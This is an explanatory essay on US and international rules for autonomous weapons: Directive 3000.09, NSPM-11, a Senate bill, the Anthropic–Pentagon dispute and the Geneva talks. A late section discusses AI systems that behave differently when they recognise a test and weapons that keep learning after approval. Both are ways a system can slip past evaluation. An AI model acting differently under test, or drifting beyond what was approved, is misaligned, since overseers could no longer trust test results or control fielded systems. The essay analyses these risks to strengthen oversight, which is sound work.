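The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a legislative text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, would require the secretary to give notice of such waivers. Notice would let others object but would not stop the weapon.

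### A new directive within 90 days

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, ordered a policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required him to review it every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public version.

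The memorandum requires AI for national security to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. A robust system must keep up its performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". That is demanding, since a weapon's error rate usually rises in places its makers did not expect. Controllability is a weaker requirement than it sounds, because it means the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action. A military could arguably meet that definition by fixing a drone's software after the drone had hit a bus.

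Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Project Maven, did not see the memorandum as a dramatic break with earlier policy. Horowitz also saw more continuity than change. Shanahan told Breaking Defense, in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, that 90 days would be enough for modest changes but a sweeping overhaul would be hard to do properly in that time. He called speed without proper testing "a catastrophe waiting to happen".

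Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, was more worried. In a letter of 12 June (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026), he warned Hegseth that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and to civilian deaths in countries that host American forces. Those countries might then close their bases or airspace to the United States, which would give an enemy a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into attacking the wrong people. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had studied this danger and whether it had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory. He had received no reply when NOTUS reported on the letter the following week, but his deadline had not yet passed.

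Gallego's point about enemies applies even to a weapon with a very low error rate in ordinary use. A single attack on a host country's civilians might be enough for a military to lose its base there.

### Congress and the new command

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would write parts of the directive into law. According to Liang, the bill would require weapons to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or end an attack, and keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. A central repository would record failures and near misses. The bill would also ban the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, though not its use in nuclear targeting.

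The supervision requirement could conflict with the committee's other aim, that the Pentagon "maximize uses" of these technologies, because jamming favours drones without a radio link. The Pentagon might argue that a timer that ends the attack is a method of termination. That would satisfy the wording, but nobody could stop a wrongful attack in the first few minutes.

The bill makes the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for ensuring that the weapons work as expected, but the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Unless Congress restores the money, the office would have more to test and far fewer people to do it. The House committee's version of the bill requires the Pentagon to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind, but leaves the details to the Pentagon. Liang thought it uncertain whether Congress would pass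 the Senate's provisions.

On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. Vincent reports that such a command needs legislation, but according to a Pentagon memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing authorities if Congress does not act. The memo sets 1 October 2027 as the date for an initial capability and describes the command's mission as building cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers.

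A single command could make common tests easier to enforce, but its large fleets would also bring the risks of scale and shared faults.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, according to a court order reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). In early 2026 the department asked for the right to use them for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

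Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He objected that "today, frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough" to run fully autonomous weapons, though he did not oppose such weapons in principle and thought they might prove critical to national defence. He wrote that he had offered to work with the department on making the systems more reliable, but that it had not accepted.

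The government holds that a supplier should not limit lawful military operations. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in April that control of those operations belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Hegseth also argued that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during an operation.

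The two sides also differ on how the quarrel began. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never objected to any particular military operation, but Breaking Defense reported that the company had questioned the use of Claude to plan operations against Venezuela and Iran.

On 27 February and 3 March, Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from dealing with it. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California struck down one designation and blocked the two bans, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) described the government's record for these steps as "slim".

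The first designation did not stand, but Hegseth had made a second under a different law. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second by two votes to one on 25 September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. It held that weighing the risks of new technology was Hegseth's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic said it disagreed and might ask the full court to review the decision.

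Both sides have cited the same weakness in the technology. At a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. They saw this as a reason for the Pentagon to distrust the supplier. Anthropic sees unreliability as a reason to keep the model out of weapons, so its argument is also stronger if the judges are right about the model.

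Amodei gave no error rates, so outsiders cannot check his claim from the statement alone. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed later in the year support the claim for language models, but not for the simpler software in most armed drones.

The Pentagon reasonably fears that a supplier could switch off a system that soldiers depend on, which would itself be a common-mode failure. NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no company can do this. But the same rule would prevent a supplier that discovered a dangerous fault from disabling every copy without the government's approval, so the government would need a fast way to disable them itself.

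A contractual limit differs from a hidden off switch because the military knows about it and can buy another product. But if every leading supplier insisted on the same limit, a few companies would be setting military policy. Elected officials have a better claim to do that, but their rules do not yet include such a limit. Once a supplier agrees to allow any lawful use, the main restrictions left are the law of war and a directive that does not ban any autonomous weapon.

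### Judgment, oversight and control

America's allies use slightly different words. The Cove quotes a British defence publication from 2024 that calls for "appropriate human oversight". A broader British policy refers to "meaningful human control" through involvement suited to the context. NATO's principles require "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. In September 2025, 42 states, not including Australia, called for meaningful human control in a joint statement at the UN talks.

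The wordings matter most when operators cannot contact the weapon. In the earlier example, a drone loses its link five minutes into an hour-long search of a town. On Horowitz's reading, the commander's informed decision before launch could be enough to meet the American standard. NATO's wording makes someone accountable for the result without requiring that anyone could have prevented it.

"Oversight" suggests that someone watches the attack while it happens. But a government that wanted to use the drone could say that the appropriate amount of oversight during a jammed flight was none. "Meaningful human control" is the hardest of the four to reconcile with this drone, because for fifty-five minutes nobody can influence which vehicle it hits.

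Horowitz writes that the American government has consistently opposed "meaningful human control" because it implies a level of supervision that many existing guided weapons do not meet. The objection is fair if control means steering or watching each weapon until impact. It is much weaker against the Red Cross's proposals, under which people control a weapon partly by limiting its targets, area and time of operation. The Phalanx could satisfy those proposals without anyone approving each shot, but the drone over the town probably could not.

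On its own, "meaningful" is as vague as "appropriate". The Cove calls the American, British and NATO wordings siblings and notes that the same law of war applies under all of them. A government that adopted the stronger phrase without limits on targets, area or time might not change how its forces fight.

### The Geneva conference

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts particular weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. On 21 November 2026 a conference in Geneva ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, JURIST reports. A group of government experts will "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether it will be legally binding.

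The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a treaty. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, though they had not necessarily promised to sign. The Red Cross regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward.

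*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) attributes the weak wording to concessions made over a long night. A clear majority had first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but accepted "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" to win over Russia and the United States. At about two in the morning, the text still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were gone by half past three. Løvold favours a treaty and was describing a closed meeting, but JURIST reports the same result.

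China has favoured a very narrow definition. In a 2018 paper for the same talks, it listed features of the weapons at issue, including that they cannot be stopped once they start and that they can learn and expand their functions beyond human expectations. A drone with a working off switch would fall outside that definition, as would the Phalanx and perhaps every other weapon now in service.

The experts already have drafts to work from, including the June 2026 text that does not settle the case of the scattered tanks. In September they adopted a report that Løvold considers heavily watered down.

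Løvold concludes that states which want binding rules must now seek them outside the convention. Governments did this with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, which the United States, Russia and China never joined. Governments could agree on such a treaty faster, and it might make autonomous weapons less respectable, but it would not bind the countries most likely to use them in large numbers.

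### Machines that learn, doubt or recognise a test

None of these texts contains a rule written for machines that model themselves, though parts of Directive 3000.09 come close. The directive requires a weapon to stop or ask an operator when it reaches its limits of time and area. To do this, the weapon must keep track of its position and how long it has been flying, which is a very simple situational self-model. A clock and a satellite receiver would be enough. The rule does not require the weapon to estimate whether it can still tell a truck from a bus.

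The directive also repeats a Pentagon principle that AI should be able to "detect and avoid unintended consequences". A good competence self-model would help with that. But the directive doesn't require a weapon to report its confidence or testers to measure whether that confidence is accurate. Officials could interpret the duty to show operators the system's status as covering both.

The rules require new tests when a weapon's software changes and a new senior review when its algorithms change substantially, but they don't make clear whether learning during a war counts as a change. If it does, a weapon that updated itself every night would need testing every morning, which would make such weapons impractical. If it doesn't, the weapon could drift far from what officials approved without anyone having to tell them. The revised directive could settle this by forbidding weapons to learn after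 approval, or by requiring engineers to collect the data, retrain the software away from the battlefield and test it before sending it back.

The directive requires realistic tests but does not require testers to check whether the machine behaves differently when it recognises a test. The data collected under its rules after a weapon enters service could reveal a difference, if someone compared them with the test results. NSPM-11 calls for standard testing methods and an AI test range. A language model might learn to recognise a permanent range with familiar features, so testers would have to vary it.

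Directive 3000.09 gives the least coverage to the machines most likely to recognise a test. Language models that plan strikes may count as decision support, and software that attacks computer networks falls under the cyber exclusion. NSPM-11 applies to both and requires AI to be steerable and controllable, but it includes no test for either property. The Senate bill covers military AI in general, not only weapons, but Liang's account of it mentions no check on confidence or test recognition.

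### Which rules reduce which risks

Each requirement works on a particular part of the problem, and several of them are still only proposals.

| Requirement | Risk it can reduce | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic testing (Directive 3000.09) | Misidentification in conditions like those of the test | Unfamiliar places, and machines that recognise tests |
| Limits on time and area (Directive 3000.09) | Long searches that pass many harmless objects | Wrong targets inside the limits |
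| Senior review (Directive 3000.09) | Weapons that enter service before anyone has examined their dangers | Exempt weapons, waivers and larger orders |
| Human judgment before launch (Directive 3000.09) | Deaths for which nobody can answer | Changes after launch |
| A way to supervise and stop (Senate bill) | Isolated errors that a person has time to notice | Jamming and simultaneous attacks |
| Records and a repository of failures (Senate bill) | A shared fault that would otherwise recur | The first time the fault appears |
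| Ban on AI nuclear launch decisions (Senate bill) | A machine starting a nuclear war by itself | Bad advice to the people who decide |
| Ban on targeting people (Red Cross proposal) | Confusing civilians with soldiers | People inside vehicles and buildings |

The repository may be the most useful of the proposals for its cost. If 100 units each see one strange error, each may dismiss it as an accident, but an office that receives all 100 reports could recognise a common fault and ground the fleet. The office would need the authority to ground the fleet, and the units would need to report mistakes that might embarrass them.

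No requirement in the table limits how many attacks a military makes or sets a minimum time for a person to spend on each one. An army could meet every requirement and still give its officers 20 seconds per target. A rule could use times measured in exercises to set a minimum for approving an attack on a person or a building, or to cap the number of weapons one supervisor may oversee. Commanders would object that the enemy will not wait. That is a good argument in missile defence, but it is weak when the target is a house that has been under surveillance for a week.

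Apart from the nuclear ban, the requirements also don't address escalation. The directive covers one military's weapons at a time, so two states could each approve a reliable weapon without knowing how the two weapons would react to each other. Two rivals could agree to keep such weapons apart in a crisis without negotiating in Geneva or finding a definition of autonomy that 128 governments can accept.
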